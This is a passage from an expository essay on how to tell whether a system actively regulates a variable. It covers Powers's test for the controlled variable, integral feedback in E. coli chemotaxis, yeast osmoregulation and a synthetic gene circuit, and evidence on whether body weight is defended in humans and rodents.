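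In this experiment, someone who tested only the four cursors would find none of them steady. The scores below are calculated for long runs with equal, unrelated disturbances and control good enough to give the chosen variable a score of −9.

| Variable the experimenter tests | Subject holds cursor 1 steady | Subject keeps cursors 1 and 4 level |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor 1 | −9 | −0.7 |
| Cursor 2 | 0 | 0 |
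| Cursor 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Cursor 4 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Gap between cursors 1 and 4 | −0.7 | −9 |

A score of −0.7 means that the cursor varies less than expected, but far more than a well-controlled variable would. A one-minute run could produce this score by chance, but after a ten-minute run the experimenter could conclude that the guess was wrong but close, and that the subject was controlling something involving both cursors 1 and 4.

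### The behavioral illusion

Someone who compared the weather with the electricity meter in the thermostat-controlled room would find that the heater uses 100 watts more for every degree the outside temperature drops. That figure is the rate at which the room loses heat, though it could easily be mistaken for a property of the thermostat. Thicker insulation would lower the figure, while a different make of thermostat would leave it the same.

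Powers calls this mistake the *behavioral illusion*. The algebra is short. Let $o$ be the system's output, $g(o)$ the effect of that output on the variable, $d$ the effect of the disturbance and $r$ the reference value. If control is nearly perfect, the variable stays at $r$, so

$$g(o) + d = r, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad o = g^{-1}(r - d)$$

The output depends on the disturbance through $g^{-1}$, the inverse of the link from output to variable, and that link lies outside the organism. The formula doesn't include how the organism turns what it senses into action.

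In the fourth experiment, Powers put a curved relation between the handle and the cursor, $g(x) = Ax + Bx^3$, and chose the constants so that each unit of handle position had three times as much effect at the edge of the range as near the centre. With $A = 1$, $B = 2$ and the edge at 1, a subject has to move the handle by 0.5 to cancel a push of 0.75 and by 1 to cancel a push of 3, so a push four times as strong brings only twice the response. An experimenter who didn't know about the formula might report that people become less sensitive to a stimulus as it grows. The subjects' responses followed the inverse of the formula, the error stayed at about 2 per cent of full scale, and most subjects noticed no difference from the first experiment.

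In a harder version, the handle's effect reversed near the centre, so the usual correction increased the error there. Subjects learned to jump across that region, and elsewhere their movements matched the inverse again.

The knee jerk may be an everyday example of a system working to hold something steady. *Living Control Systems*, an article on honey bees (not Powers's book of the same title), describes the kick as the thigh muscle resisting the stretch caused by the doctor's hammer. If so, the kick corrects a disturbance, though it looks like a simple reaction to a stimulus.

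Marken (2014), in *Doing Research on Purpose*, goes much further. He thinks the causal relations psychologists find between experimental conditions and behaviour are probably illusions of this kind, because the conditions disturb something the subjects control and the behaviour corrects the disturbance. The algebra supports this only where the condition disturbs a controlled variable, which experimenters have to show by running the test in each case. Powers himself warns against assuming that every behaviour involves control.

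It also applies only where control is strong. The proportional tank's pump removed only 80 per cent of what the hose added. That share, $k/(b + k)$, depends on the gain $k$ as well as the leak $b$, so the response contained information about the pump. With a gain of 19.9 the share would be 99.5 per cent, and an observer would learn almost nothing about the pump except that it worked. Fast disturbances also reveal the organism's own properties, because no controller can keep up with them. Powers deliberately kept his disturbances slow.

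### Paying for pellets

Powers applies the same equation to a standard animal experiment, in which a rat gets one pellet of food for every $n$ presses of a lever. He assumes that the rat controls the rate at which pellets arrive. If the experimenter also drops free pellets into the dish, the prediction is

$$\text{presses per minute} = n \times (\text{target rate} - \text{free food rate})$$

If a rat has a target of 2 pellets a minute and each pellet takes 10 presses, it should press 20 times a minute. If each pellet takes 20 presses, it should press 40 times a minute. If each pellet still takes 10 presses but the rat also gets one free pellet every two minutes, it should press 15 times a minute. With 2 free pellets a minute, it should stop pressing. A rat that always pressed 20 times a minute would get only 1 pellet a minute when each pellet took 20 presses, and it would keep pressing at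 the same rate when given free food.

One observation gives the target, and the formula then predicts the pressing rate for any number of presses required per piece of food and any amount of free food. Powers says the predictions agree with what experimenters have seen: trainers get animals to press very fast by requiring more presses for each piece of food, and animals stop pressing when enough food arrives free. These observations match the direction of the predicted changes, but he gives no table of pressing rates to compare with the formula.

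He also recommends using free food to measure the target, which works even when control is weak. In the tank that rested 20 litres short of its reference, an experimenter can find the reference by adding water from outside. The pump slows down as the level rises and stops when it reaches the reference of 120 litres. With an animal, the method may give too low a figure, because a slightly hungry rat might not bother to work for a few more pellets.

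Real animals depart from the formula as the number of presses required for each portion of food rises. Experimenters generally find that animals at first press more and keep their intake almost constant. As the requirement rises further, they press more still, but not enough to keep intake from falling. When the requirement is high enough, they press less.

Weak control could explain the falling intake. Suppose the rat has a target of 2 pellets a minute, and presses 300 times a minute for each pellet per minute it falls short. If each pellet takes 10 presses, the rat makes about 19 presses a minute and gets 1.94 pellets. If each pellet takes 100 presses, it makes 150 presses a minute and gets 1.5 pellets. Each press now brings a tenth as much food, so the loop gain has fallen from 30 to 3. Saturation could produce the same falling curve. If each pellet takes 100 presses, a rat that can't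 press more than 100 times a minute gets only 1 pellet a minute, however large its shortfall.

Neither a weak response nor saturation explains why a rat would press less when food requires more presses. A controller with a fixed target and a weak response presses more each time the requirement rises, and a saturated one keeps pressing at its maximum rate. When the pressing rate falls, something else must be reducing it, such as fatigue or the rat weighing effort against food. Powers concedes in a footnote that excessive effort on extreme schedules would act as a disturbance. But the simple formula then gives no prediction for those schedules, where it would be easiest to tell a defended intake from a compromise between food and effort.

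### Wrong guesses and stiff springs

The test begins with a guess about what the system is holding steady, and people are bad at guessing this. In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) filmed two people whose pens pulled on opposite loops of a rubber band with a knot in the middle. One person moved freely, while the other had been told to keep the knot over a dot on the whiteboard. None of the 102 volunteers in the first study worked out the instruction from the 32-second film. In an online study, 26 of 203 people who hadn't seen the demonstration before got it right. Many viewers thought the second person was drawing something, such as a map of Crete or two boxing kangaroos.

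Telling people to watch the right place didn't help much either. In a third study, five of 40 people told to watch the knot answered correctly, compared with four of 39 told to watch the pen. The side effects of control can be much more noticeable than the controlled variable, which hardly moves.

A wrong guess can also pass the test. Some viewers answered that the second person was doing the opposite of the first. With two equal loops of rubber, mirroring the other pen keeps the knot over the dot, so the first five steps would support either answer. The experimenter needs a disturbance that affects one candidate and not the other. If the first person's loop were twice as stiff, the second would have to move about twice as far to hold the knot, whereas someone who was only mirroring would move as before. In the lever experiment, pellets per minute and calories per minute rise and fall together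 until the experimenter changes the size of the pellets. If doubling the pellet size halves the pressing, the rat is controlling something closer to calories.

The first five steps of the test detect opposition to a disturbance, but that opposition may be active or passive. To distinguish a disturbance from its effect, Powers's manual for *DEMO1* describes a tree whose branches someone has secretly wired in place. The wind still pushes on the branches, but they don't move, and an observer could deduce that something is pulling back. The wires pass most of the test, because the branches move much less than the wind would normally move them and the pull of the wires rises and falls in almost exact opposition to the wind. A stiff spring would do the same.

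The correlation between the variable and the output can help distinguish a control system from a spring. A spring's pull is proportional to how far it has stretched, so the two are almost perfectly correlated, unlike the cursor and the handle in Powers's data. A low correlation is therefore evidence against a spring, provided that the gauge is fine enough to measure the small movements of a stiff one, but a high correlation isn't evidence for a spring, because a simple proportional controller produces it too. The source of energy may help more, since a spring can give back only the energy that the disturbance put into it, while the driver's steering and the room's heater draw on a separate supply.

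The sixth step is the most direct way to separate the two, since a spring doesn't sense the variable and so has no information to block. But the experimenter has to block the information and leave the mechanical connections alone. Cutting the wires would also set the branches moving, even though the wires don't sense the wind. Powers's strips of card avoid this confusion because the cursor has no physical hold on the subject's hand and can affect it only through the eyes. In an animal, a nerve or a hormone may do several jobs, so removing it can change the flows as well as the signal. A false reading is then more informative than no reading, because a controller will move the variable to a new level that matches the error, as the tank's pump did when its float read 10 litres too low.

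## Do the tests give the right answer where the mechanism is known?

A test for hidden regulation should give the right answer on a system whose mechanism is already known. Biologists understand the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* and baker's yeast well enough to check this. Engineers have also built a bacterium regulated by feedback and a copy without the feedback.

### A bacterium that recovers its tumbling rate

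*E. coli* swims in fairly straight runs, interrupted by brief tumbles that turn it in a new direction. When the concentration of an attractant such as the amino acid aspartate rises, the cell tumbles less often, so it tends to keep swimming towards the source. If the concentration then stays high, the tumbling rate climbs back to its old value. Biologists call this return *adaptation*, and *perfect adaptation* if it is complete.

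The aspartate is a sustained disturbance, and the cell compensates for it by modifying its receptors. The enzyme CheR attaches small chemical tags (methyl groups) to the receptors, which makes them more active and makes the cell tumble more. Another enzyme, CheB, removes the tags.

A complete return could depend on a chance match between the rates of these reactions, in which case changing the amount of one enzyme would prevent it. Or it could follow from how the reactions are connected, whatever their rates. Yi and colleagues credit Barkai, Alon, Surette and Leibler with the evidence that the connections are responsible. The experimenters replaced the gene for CheR with a copy they could turn up or down, and varied the amount of this enzyme about a hundredfold. At each level, they filmed swimming cells with and without a large dose of aspartate and compared the tumbling rates once both were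 steady. In normal cells, the ratio of the two rates was 0.98 ± 0.05, where 1 means perfect adaptation.

| Property | Effect of raising CheR from 0.4 to 6 times the normal amount |
|---|---|
| Ratio of steady tumbling rates without and with aspartate | No change beyond experimental error |
| Time to recover halfway | Fell from 23 minutes to about 1 |
| Steady tumbling rate | Rose about threefold |

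So the cell defends its tumbling rate against aspartate but not against a change in its own CheR, and it doesn't hold its recovery time steady at all. An experimenter who varied only CheR would have seen the tumbling rate change and might have called it a settling point.

Barkai and Leibler's model explains both results. In a simplified version, CheR adds tags at a constant rate $R$, while CheB removes them only from active receptors, at a rate $B$ times the receptors' activity $A$. The number of tags $m$ then follows

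$$\frac{dm}{dt} = R - BA$$

and stops changing only when $A = R/B$, however much aspartate there is. The integral tank followed the same kind of rule when it settled at 0.25 divided by 0.0025. Yi and colleagues showed that integral control is built into the full model, and argued that perfect adaptation needs some form of it if the adaptation is to survive changes in the cell's proteins.

More CheR increases $R$, which raises the resting activity. It also speeds recovery from a large dose of aspartate. The dose almost silences the receptors, so CheB removes very few tags and they build up at nearly the full rate $R$.

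Active receptors also boost CheB through another enzyme. In the same experiments, cells with a shortened CheB that couldn't receive this boost still adapted exactly, so this feedback loop isn't needed for exact adaptation, although biologists had often assumed that it produced it. Finding a feedback loop in a wiring diagram therefore doesn't show that the loop produces the adaptation.

Other bacteria may defend more than *E. coli* does. *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis* models *Bacillus subtilis*, which has two additional feedback loops. The model predicts that the steady level of the signal that controls swimming hardly depends on the amounts of CheR and CheB, whereas in *E. coli* it does depend on them.

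Later measurements showed that adaptation in *E. coli* is not always "perfect". Neumann, Vladimirov and colleagues (2014), in *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, found that adaptation becomes less precise as the concentration of attractant rises. *Phenotypic diversity and temporal variability in a bacterial signaling network* found that precision also varies between cells, with a standard deviation of 40 per cent of the mean. The earlier experiment averaged 100 to 400 cells at each time point, so it showed an exact return for the average, not for every cell.

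### Locating the integrator in yeast

A yeast cell keeps more dissolved material inside than there is outside, so water flows in and keeps the cell under the pressure it needs to bud. Extra salt in the surroundings draws water out, and the cell shrinks within about 20 seconds. A signalling protein called Hog1 then gathers in the nucleus, and the cell accumulates glycerol, which draws water back in.

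In *A systems-level analysis of perfect adaptation in yeast osmoregulation*, Muzzey, Gómez-Uribe and colleagues (2009) used a microscope to track the volume of individual yeast cells and the level of Hog1 in their nuclei. After a step increase in salt, nuclear Hog1 returned to its earlier level in about 25 minutes. When the researchers reduced the supply of the enzyme that activates Hog1, the response was weaker, but Hog1 still returned completely. They concluded that the loop contained an integrator and set out to find where it was.

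They divided the loop into four groups of reactions:

- those that link the loss of pressure to Hog1;
- those through which Hog1 promotes glycerol;
- those that promote glycerol without Hog1;
- those that make and accumulate the glycerol itself.

Each group might or might not contain an integrator, which gives 16 possible arrangements. The researchers then ruled arrangements out.

In a feedback loop, everything upstream of the last integrator returns to its old value, while everything downstream stays changed. For example, the tank's level returned to 100 litres, but the pump's rate did not return to zero. Since Hog1 recovered completely, an integrator had to be downstream of it.

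The size of the Hog1 response also suggested a single integrator between Hog1 and glycerol. As the researchers increased the salt, the peak levelled off, but the area under the curve of Hog1 against time kept growing in proportion to the salt. A single integrator would produce this pattern because the cell needs glycerol in proportion to the salt, and the integrator adds up the Hog1 signal until there is enough. With two integrators in series, the area would not have stayed proportional to the salt.

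Next, to cut the loop, the researchers altered Hog1 so that a drug could stop it from acting on other proteins. In drugged cells the volume did not recover, glycerol rose only slightly, and Hog1 stayed in the nucleus. Cells with ordinary Hog1 still adapted in the presence of the drug, so the drug alone didn't prevent adaptation, much as covering the wrong cursor left Powers's subjects undisturbed. When the researchers washed the salt away, the drugged Hog1 left the nucleus, so it had not become stuck there.

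Finally, they raised the salt gradually over nearly 45 minutes instead of all at once. A single integrator can't fully cancel a disturbance that keeps growing. If the flow from the neighbour's hose in the tank example rose by 0.01 litres a day every day, the integral pump would have to change its rate just as fast. It does that only when the deviation is $0.01/0.0025 = 4$ litres, so the tank would stay at 104. Two integrators in series would remove that error too. In the yeast, neither volume nor Hog1 returned to its old level while the salt was rising, but both did soon after it stopped.

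Hog1 may not have reached a steady level before the ramp ended. But Muzzey and colleagues calculate that even on a pessimistic extrapolation, it would have needed more than two hours to adapt, and the salt would probably have killed the cells by then. The ramp alone would have been misleading, because a system that stays off target for as long as the disturbance grows looks badly regulated.

The team also measured the cells' effort by tracking glycerol inside the cells, outside them and in total, because a cell can gain glycerol by making more or by leaking less. Salt briefly reduced the leak with or without the drug, but it raised production only if Hog1 could act. Once the cells had recovered, glycerol accumulated at the same rate as before the salt, but production and leakage were both higher. Measuring only net accumulation would have suggested that the effort was over.

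The only remaining arrangement had a single integrator in the reactions through which Hog1 promotes glycerol production. The evidence for it is good but not conclusive. The researchers rejected the closest alternative, an integrator in glycerol production itself, only as extremely improbable. Several integrating reactions working in parallel would also have given the same results as one. The tests showed where in the system integration happens but did not identify the molecule responsible. When the researchers deleted a gene in their leading candidate, a change known to remove almost 95 per cent of the activity of the enzymes involved, the cells adapted just as well as before.

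A different kind of model may fit the yeast data as well. *Ultrasensitive Negative Feedback Control* explains the data with feedback that responds very steeply to small changes. This is in effect a very high gain, which could leave an error too small to measure. Nobody had independently established where the integrator is in yeast, so the result can't fully validate the method that produced it.

### A controller built to order

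Aoki, Lillacci and colleagues (2019), in *A universal biomolecular integral feedback controller for robust perfect adaptation*, knew the answer because they put the controller into *E. coli* themselves. It uses two proteins that bind and cancel each other one for one. The experimenters added a chemical to set the rate $\mu$ at which the cell makes the first protein, SigW. The cell makes the second, RsiW, at a rate $\theta x$, proportional to the output $x$. Free SigW switches on the genes for the output, here a protein called AraC.

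Write $z_1$ and $z_2$ for the amounts of free SigW and RsiW, and $\eta$ for how readily they bind. Then

$$\frac{dz_1}{dt} = \mu - \eta z_1 z_2, \qquad \frac{dz_2}{dt} = \theta x - \eta z_1 z_2$$

Subtracting one equation from the other removes the binding term:

$$\frac{d(z_1 - z_2)}{dt} = \mu - \theta x$$

The surplus of SigW over RsiW is therefore a running total of how far the output $x$ has fallen short of $\mu/\theta$, and it stops changing only when $x = \mu/\theta$. The unregulated copy of the circuit has no gene for RsiW, so its output cannot affect its own production.

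The team disturbed the cells by switching on an enzyme that breaks down the output protein and leaving it on. In the regulated cells, the output dipped briefly, then returned to virtually the same steady level. In the unregulated cells, it fell by more than 40 per cent under most of the conditions tested. A fall of 40 per cent means that the cells were losing the protein about two-thirds faster than before. If the enzyme worked equally fast in the regulated cells, they must have been making about two-thirds more of the protein to keep its level steady.

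The test gave the right answer here, but the researchers had to take care with the measurement. They tracked AraC indirectly, by measuring the glow of a fluorescent protein that the cell makes alongside it, and the enzyme attacked both proteins. At first it broke down AraC more efficiently than the fluorescent protein. If they had left this difference in place, the controller would have replaced the missing AraC by making more of both proteins, and the glow would have ended up above its starting level. They gave AraC a weaker degradation tag to bring the two breakdown rates closer together.

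The controller fully cancelled the disturbance only over about a threefold range of outputs. Outside that range an error appeared, though it was always smaller than in the unregulated cells. The team had expected something like this, because genes can be expressed only so fast and because growing cells dilute the controller's proteins. Dilution shrinks the running total of errors, so the controller no longer integrates them perfectly. An experimenter who tested outside the range might have reported proportional control, or a moving set point, even though the designers had built the circuit around an integrator.

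The spread between cells was also misleading, because regulated cells tended to differ from one another more than unregulated ones. Mathematically, this type of controller guarantees only the average, over the population or over a long time in one cell, and it amplifies random variation around that average. Anyone who compared snapshots of the two populations and assumed the more uniform one was regulated would have picked the wrong strain.

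In another experiment, the team replaced the fluorescent protein with an enzyme that the cells needed to grow, and lowered the temperature from 37 to 30 °C. The regulated cells kept up their growth rate, while the unregulated ones slowed significantly. The circuit senses AraC and has no sensor for growth, so it was not defending the growth rate itself. Growth held steady because the cell makes the growth enzyme together with AraC. If the cells were starved of some other nutrient, growth should slow, because the controller could not compensate.

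### A return to baseline without feedback

All three cases involved feedback, and in all three the quantity came back. But a quantity's return doesn't prove that feedback is present. *Cumulative dose responses for adapting biological systems* explains that adaptation generally relies on either negative feedback or an *incoherent feedforward loop*. In such a loop, an input activates both the output and something that inhibits the output (Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues, 2016, *Processing Oscillatory Signals by Incoherent Feedforward Loops*). The loop is called incoherent because its two branches work against each other. *A systems biology analysis of long and short-term memories of osmotic stress*, which concerns fungi, includes an incoherent feedforward loop among the networks that can adapt perfectly.

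The biochemical circuit of Bin and colleagues, in which an input $v$ promotes the output $y$ and also an inhibitor $m$, is a loop of this kind. With all four rate constants equal to 1, the equations are

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = v - m, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = \frac{v}{m} - y$$

When the input $v$ is 1, the output rests at 1. If $v$ doubles permanently, the output rises by 28 per cent and then returns to exactly 1. To an observer who changes only the input, the output looks like a perfectly defended set point.

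If we leave the input alone and make the cell break down the output twice as fast, as Aoki and colleagues did with their enzyme, the last term becomes $2y$, and the output falls to 0.5 and stays there. The inhibitor doesn't respond because its level depends on the input, not the output. A chemical with a steady supply and no circuit would also fall by half, so the loop does nothing to resist this disturbance.

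In the integral loop in *Accurate Encoding and Decoding by Single Cells*, by comparison, the control variable stops changing only when the output equals 1. If the output breaks down twice as fast, it falls below 1, and the control variable drifts until production has doubled and the output returns to 1. So to expose a feedforward loop, a disturbance must act on the output by a route the input branch doesn't sense. This prediction comes from the equations. Aoki and colleagues compared their controller with an open-loop circuit, not a feedforward one.

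Varying the internal proteins exposes some feedforward loops but not all. In the feedforward model in *Accurate Encoding and Decoding by Single Cells*, the input multiplies production by $e^{bu}$, and the inhibitor multiplies it by a factor that settles at $e^{-bu}$. The product is 1 only because the exponents match. If the inhibitor's exponent were 10 per cent too small, an input of $bu = 2$ would leave the output at $e^{0.2}$, or 22 per cent too high. Reeves (2019), in *The engineering principles of combining a transcriptional incoherent feedforward loop*, says engineers finely tune feedforward controllers for this reason, and usually combine them with negative feedback.

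The circuit of Bin and colleagues needs no such match, because changing one of its rate constants moves the resting level but leaves the return complete. The same thing happened in *E. coli* when experimenters varied CheR. That result ruled out adaptation that depends on fine tuning, but it couldn't by itself rule out every feedforward loop. The case for feedback in *E. coli* also rests on biochemistry, particularly evidence that CheB acts on active receptors and so responds to the output.

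A ramp doesn't distinguish feedback from feedforward either, since a feedforward loop can also stay off target while its input keeps rising. The drug gives better evidence in yeast, because stopping Hog1 from acting on other proteins prevented the recovery. If Hog1 only reflected the activity of a feedforward loop that ran without it, the recovery would still have happened.

Where nobody can disturb the output separately from the input, random fluctuations might help distinguish feedforward from negative feedback. *Frequency spectra and the color of cellular noise* argues from theory that fluctuations in single cells have different frequency spectra under the two mechanisms. A system may contain both, so recovery after a disturbance to the output is evidence of feedback but doesn't rule out a feedforward branch that also responds to the input.

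| Test | What it separated | Where it misled, or could have |
|---|---|---|
| Step change in the input | Complete adaptation from a lasting shift | A feedforward loop also returns to baseline |
| Changing the amount of a protein (*E. coli*) | Adaptation built into the wiring from a lucky match of rates | The resting level moved, as a settling point would; some feedforward loops would give the same result |
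| Gradual ramp (yeast) | One integrator from two in series | Taken alone, it looks like poor regulation |
| Blocking Hog1's action (yeast) | Recovery that needs Hog1 from recovery that doesn't | Side effects of the drug could have passed for a broken loop without the controls |
| Measuring production and leakage (yeast) | Making more glycerol from losing less | Net accumulation returned to normal while production stayed high |
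| Breaking down the output (built circuit) | Integral feedback from no feedback; in theory, also feedback from feedforward | An error appears outside the controller's working range |
| Lowering the temperature (built circuit) | Regulated from unregulated cells | Growth looked like the sensed quantity, but the circuit senses AraC |
| Comparing the spread between cells (built circuit) | Nothing reliable | The regulated cells tended to vary more |

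## What happens when body weight or diet is changed on purpose?

Researchers have run versions of most of the tests on people, rats and mice, but they can't check the answer against a blueprint because nobody designed the system that regulates human weight, if there is one. They have held weight away from its usual level and measured the effort required, changed the food and changed it back, damaged a part of the brain that may belong to the controller, and supplied a hormone that may be its signal. The results are good evidence that something in the body counteracts weight loss, but they are much less clear about which quantity the body defends.

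### Energy use at a displaced weight

If an experimenter holds the proportional tank at 90 litres instead of 100, the pump adds 4 litres a day for as long as the level stays there. A constant level makes the pump's response easy to measure because nothing else is changing.

An experiment published in 1995 did much the same with people. Researchers measured 24-hour energy expenditure in 18 obese people and 23 people who had never been obese, at their usual weight and again while they maintained a weight 10 to 20 per cent lower after underfeeding or 10 per cent higher after overfeeding. The table gives the average change in kilocalories (kcal) a day per kilogram of *fat-free mass* (everything in the body except fat), with standard deviations after the ± signs.

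| Weight maintained | Never obese | Obese |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 per cent below usual | −6 ± 3 | −8 ± 5 |
| 10 per cent above usual | +9 ± 7 | +8 ± 4 |

For someone with 50 kg of fat-free mass, a fall of 6 kcal per kilogram comes to 300 kcal a day.

Some of the drop in energy use after weight loss could be passive. According to *The Rise and Fall of Physiological Theories of the Control of Human Eating Behavior*, a lighter body uses less energy even without regulation because it has less lean tissue and takes less energy to move. Dividing energy use by fat-free mass removes most of the effect of lean tissue, but not the effect of moving a lighter body.

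About half of the fall was in resting expenditure, which doesn't include the energy used to carry weight. That half is the better evidence of active compensation. It may be an underestimate, because people who lose weight lose proportionally more muscle than liver or kidney. Liver and kidney burn far more energy per kilogram than muscle does, so the remaining lean tissue should use more energy per kilogram than before. After weight gain, however, nearly all the extra expenditure was outside rest, where a heavier body would use more energy anyway.

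Müller, Enderle and Bosy-Westphal (2016), in *Changes in Energy Expenditure with Weight Gain and Weight Loss in Humans*, define *adaptive thermogenesis* as the part of the change in energy expenditure that neither the amount nor the composition of fat-free mass explains. The 2025 review *Metabolic and appetitive regulation of adipocyte mass during treatment of obesity*, which treats set points as narrow ranges, puts this unexplained fall at 15 to 20 per cent of daily expenditure in obese people who lose weight by dieting. According to the review, the fall does not lessen while weight stays down and ends only when the fat returns.

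Not every study finds reduced energy expenditure after weight loss. Researchers compared women who had slimmed to a normal weight, losing 12.9 kg on average, with women of similar age and build who had never been obese. The two groups used the same amount of energy at rest and after meals. Four years later, the slimmed women had regained 10.9 kg on average, while the others had gained 1.7 kg, and the earlier measurements of expenditure didn't predict who would gain. Comparing different people can miss a fall that shows up when the same person is measured before and after losing weight. Still, a slow metabolism seems unlikely to explain this regain, which leaves eating and physical activity as possible causes.

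### A calorie loss that patients don't notice

Dieting is a poor way to measure how appetite responds to weight loss, because dieters deliberately eat less. An experimenter needs to remove energy from the body while leaving the person free to eat. Canagliflozin, a diabetes drug in the class called SGLT2 inhibitors, does roughly this by making the kidneys pass more glucose into the urine. In terms of the tank, the drug causes a sustained increase in outflow, which a rise in food intake may oppose.

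*How Strongly Does Appetite Counter Weight Loss?* (2016) used data from 153 patients who took canagliflozin in a 52-week placebo-controlled trial. The patients lost weight without being directly aware of the energy deficit, though they could weigh themselves. The researchers calculated how much each patient's intake must have changed to produce the observed weights. According to *Weight Loss Leads to Strong Increase in Appetite*, a summary from NIDDK, the US institute for diabetes research, appetite rose in proportion to the weight lost until the loss levelled off. A later modelling paper, *Physiology of the Weight Loss Plateau after Calorie Restriction, GLP-1 Receptor Agonism, and Bariatric Surgery*, gives the estimated increase as 95 kcal a day for every kilogram lost.

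That number is a gain, and it makes appetite a proportional controller. Suppose the drug removes $L$ kcal a day, appetite adds $k$ kcal a day per kilogram lost, and the smaller body saves $b$ kcal a day per kilogram. Weight stops falling when the savings and the extra food together match the loss, which happens after a loss of

$$w = \frac{L}{k + b}$$

kilograms. This is the formula for the tank's steady-state error. With $L = 300$ and $b = 25$, round figures chosen for illustration, a person whose appetite didn't respond would lose 12 kg. With $k = 95$, the same person loses 2.5 kg.

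Real patients show a gap of about this size. *Exploring the disconnect*, a 2025 review, describes a trial of a similar drug, empagliflozin, in which patients lost about 3 kg, compared with a predicted loss of about 11 kg. By the end, they were eating about 270 kcal a day more than at the start, or about 90 kcal a day for each kilogram lost.

As with the tank and its passive twin, we can infer only the sum $k + b$ from weight alone, so the canagliflozin trial's estimate of the appetite response is only as good as its assumed figure for expenditure. But that figure would have to be very wrong to remove the appetite response altogether. In the example, expenditure would have to fall by 120 kcal a day per kilogram lost. The unexplained fall in expenditure in the 1995 experiment was about 300 kcal a day in a person with 50 kg of fat-free mass. If that person had lost 8 kg, the fall was below 40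 kcal a day per kilogram, and adding the energy that the lost tissue used to burn doesn't bring it near 120.

Direct measurements of eating give less support to the idea that people eat more on these drugs. *Changes in daily intake of nutrients and foods including confectionery after the initiation of empagliflozin*, a 2024 pilot study, cites several studies in which people taking them ate no more than before. *Central Responses to SGLT2 Inhibition*, a 2026 review, describes a 24-week trial of empagliflozin that found no consistent change in appetite hormones after meals or in how hungry patients felt. The review also warns against treating calculated intake as measured intake. However, food records are so inaccurate that they could easily miss an extra 250 kcal a day, which is about the size of a snack. The shortfall in weight loss is well established, and extra eating is the most likely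 explanation, but nobody has identified the signal that causes it.

Experimenters can both measure and limit how much a mouse eats. *Exploring the disconnect* reports that mice on canagliflozin ate about 40 per cent more and kept their weight. When experimenters fixed the amount of food, mice on the same drug lost both weight and muscle. Fixing the food is equivalent to jamming the tank's pump, because it blocks the suspected output, eating more, and lets the disturbance take effect.

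Extra eating after weight loss doesn't always just restore the old weight, though. *Weight loss by sodium-glucose co-transporter 2 inhibitor canagliflozin is followed by rebound*, a 2026 study, tested the drug in db/db mice, which have a defective leptin receptor. Their weight tended to drop for two days. Then they ate more, and by day 13 they had gained more weight than untreated db/db mice. Something other than leptin must have driven the eating, since these mice can't respond to it normally. Defence of a fixed weight doesn't describe the result very well either, because the treated mice overshot the untreated ones. Mice that had grown fat on a rich diet kept off the weight they lost on the drug, and their body temperature and activity rose.

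### Changing the food and changing it back

The 2018 review by Müller and colleagues describes a rat experiment, published by Rothwell and Stock in 1979, that can be cited as evidence for either a defended set point or an equilibrium that depends on the environment. Rats on a diet rich in fat and sugar overate and gained far more weight than rats on an ordinary mixed diet. When the experimenters switched them back to the mixed diet, without restricting how much they ate, they returned to the weight of rats that had eaten the mixed diet all along.

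A supporter of the set point can treat the rich food as a sustained disturbance that pushed weight off its target, so weight went back once the rich food was removed. A supporter of the settling point sees the food as one of the conditions that determine the balance, so the old food brings back the old balance. Wirtshafter and Davis's model, in which tastier food raises the weight that the rats defend, also predicts that weight will go back.

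All three accounts predict the same final weight because the experimenters restored the original conditions. The rats' food intake just after the switch would be more informative. If a fat rat eats as much as a lean rat whose weight is steady, the fat rat loses weight passively because it uses more energy. If it eats less than the lean rat, it is actively compensating.

In *Nutrigenomics of Body Weight Regulation* (2014), Keijer, Hoevenaars and colleagues describe diet-switching experiments on mice, done in their own and other laboratories with tighter control of the food. The two diets had the same ingredients in different proportions of fat and carbohydrate. Some mice switched from the high-fat diet to the low-fat one, and others did the reverse. The last diet eaten determined the animals' weight, body fat, food intake, energy expenditure and hormone levels, whatever they had eaten before.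 The mice did adjust how much they ate after a switch, but not enough to keep their weight constant. Keijer and colleagues concluded that the results contradict the set point theory and support the settling point theory.

That conclusion goes further than the data. Suppose a mouse eats 4 grams of food a day at 4 kcal per gram, for a total of 16 kcal. On richer food with 5 kcal per gram, it would have to cut back to 3.2 grams to get the same energy. If it eats 3.5 grams, it gets 17.5 kcal and gains weight, even though it has avoided more than half of the extra energy that 4 grams would have supplied. Proportional control produces this kind of incomplete correction. The mouse studies are evidence against complete compensation, and against the idea that a period of obesity permanently raises the weight an animal defends, but they are compatible with weak feedback around a weight.

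Eating less of a richer food also doesn't prove that there is feedback from weight, because the mouse may be responding to the energy it senses in its gut. Keijer and colleagues accept that feedback mechanisms operate, but point out that these may respond to many cues and need not exist to defend body weight. Timing could help identify the cue. If a mouse cuts its intake at the first few meals, before its weight has changed, a change in weight can't be the cause.

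The choice of comparison diet also matters. In some other experiments that switched mice between a purified high-fat diet and ordinary low-fat laboratory chow, high-fat feeding had lasting effects, as if it had moved a set point. But chow differs from a purified diet in more than its fat content, for example in its protein. Keijer and colleagues suggest that such differences alter the tendency to become obese. An experiment returns an animal to its original conditions only if it restores everything about the original diet.

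### Rats that defend a lower weight

Experimenters can also interfere with the suspected controller. When they destroy a rat's lateral hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, the rat stops eating for a time. If it survives, it starts eating again but stays lighter than an intact rat. The damage may have left the rat less able to eat, or the rat may still be able to eat normally but defend a lower weight.

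In 1977, Mitchel and Keesey tested whether lesioned rats would "defend" their lowered weight, that is, return to it after losing more. They restricted the rats' food until the rats lost more weight, then let them eat freely. The rats regained the weight and returned to their earlier growth curve, which was still below that of intact rats. Müller and colleagues list the finding among those that people take as evidence for a set point. By itself it is weak evidence, because weight at a settling point also recovers after a brief disturbance.

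An earlier experiment by Powley and Keesey is more convincing. They starved some rats until they were thin before making the lesion. These rats began eating again much sooner than rats lesioned at full weight. If the lesion simply made eating difficult, the thin rats should have had at least as much trouble. The usual refusal to eat looks more like the response of an animal that is now above the weight it defends.

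Keesey and colleagues later compared the rats' energy expenditure with what their size predicted. Across animals of different sizes, resting expenditure rises roughly with the three-quarters power of body weight. A rat that drops from 400 to 320 grams, a loss of 20 per cent, should therefore use about 15 per cent less energy ($0.8^{0.75} \approx 0.85$) simply because it is smaller. An intact rat starved down to a lower weight uses less than this rule predicts, while a lesioned rat at its own reduced weight uses about the predicted amount. So even when the two weigh the same, only the intact rat is actively opposing its weight loss.

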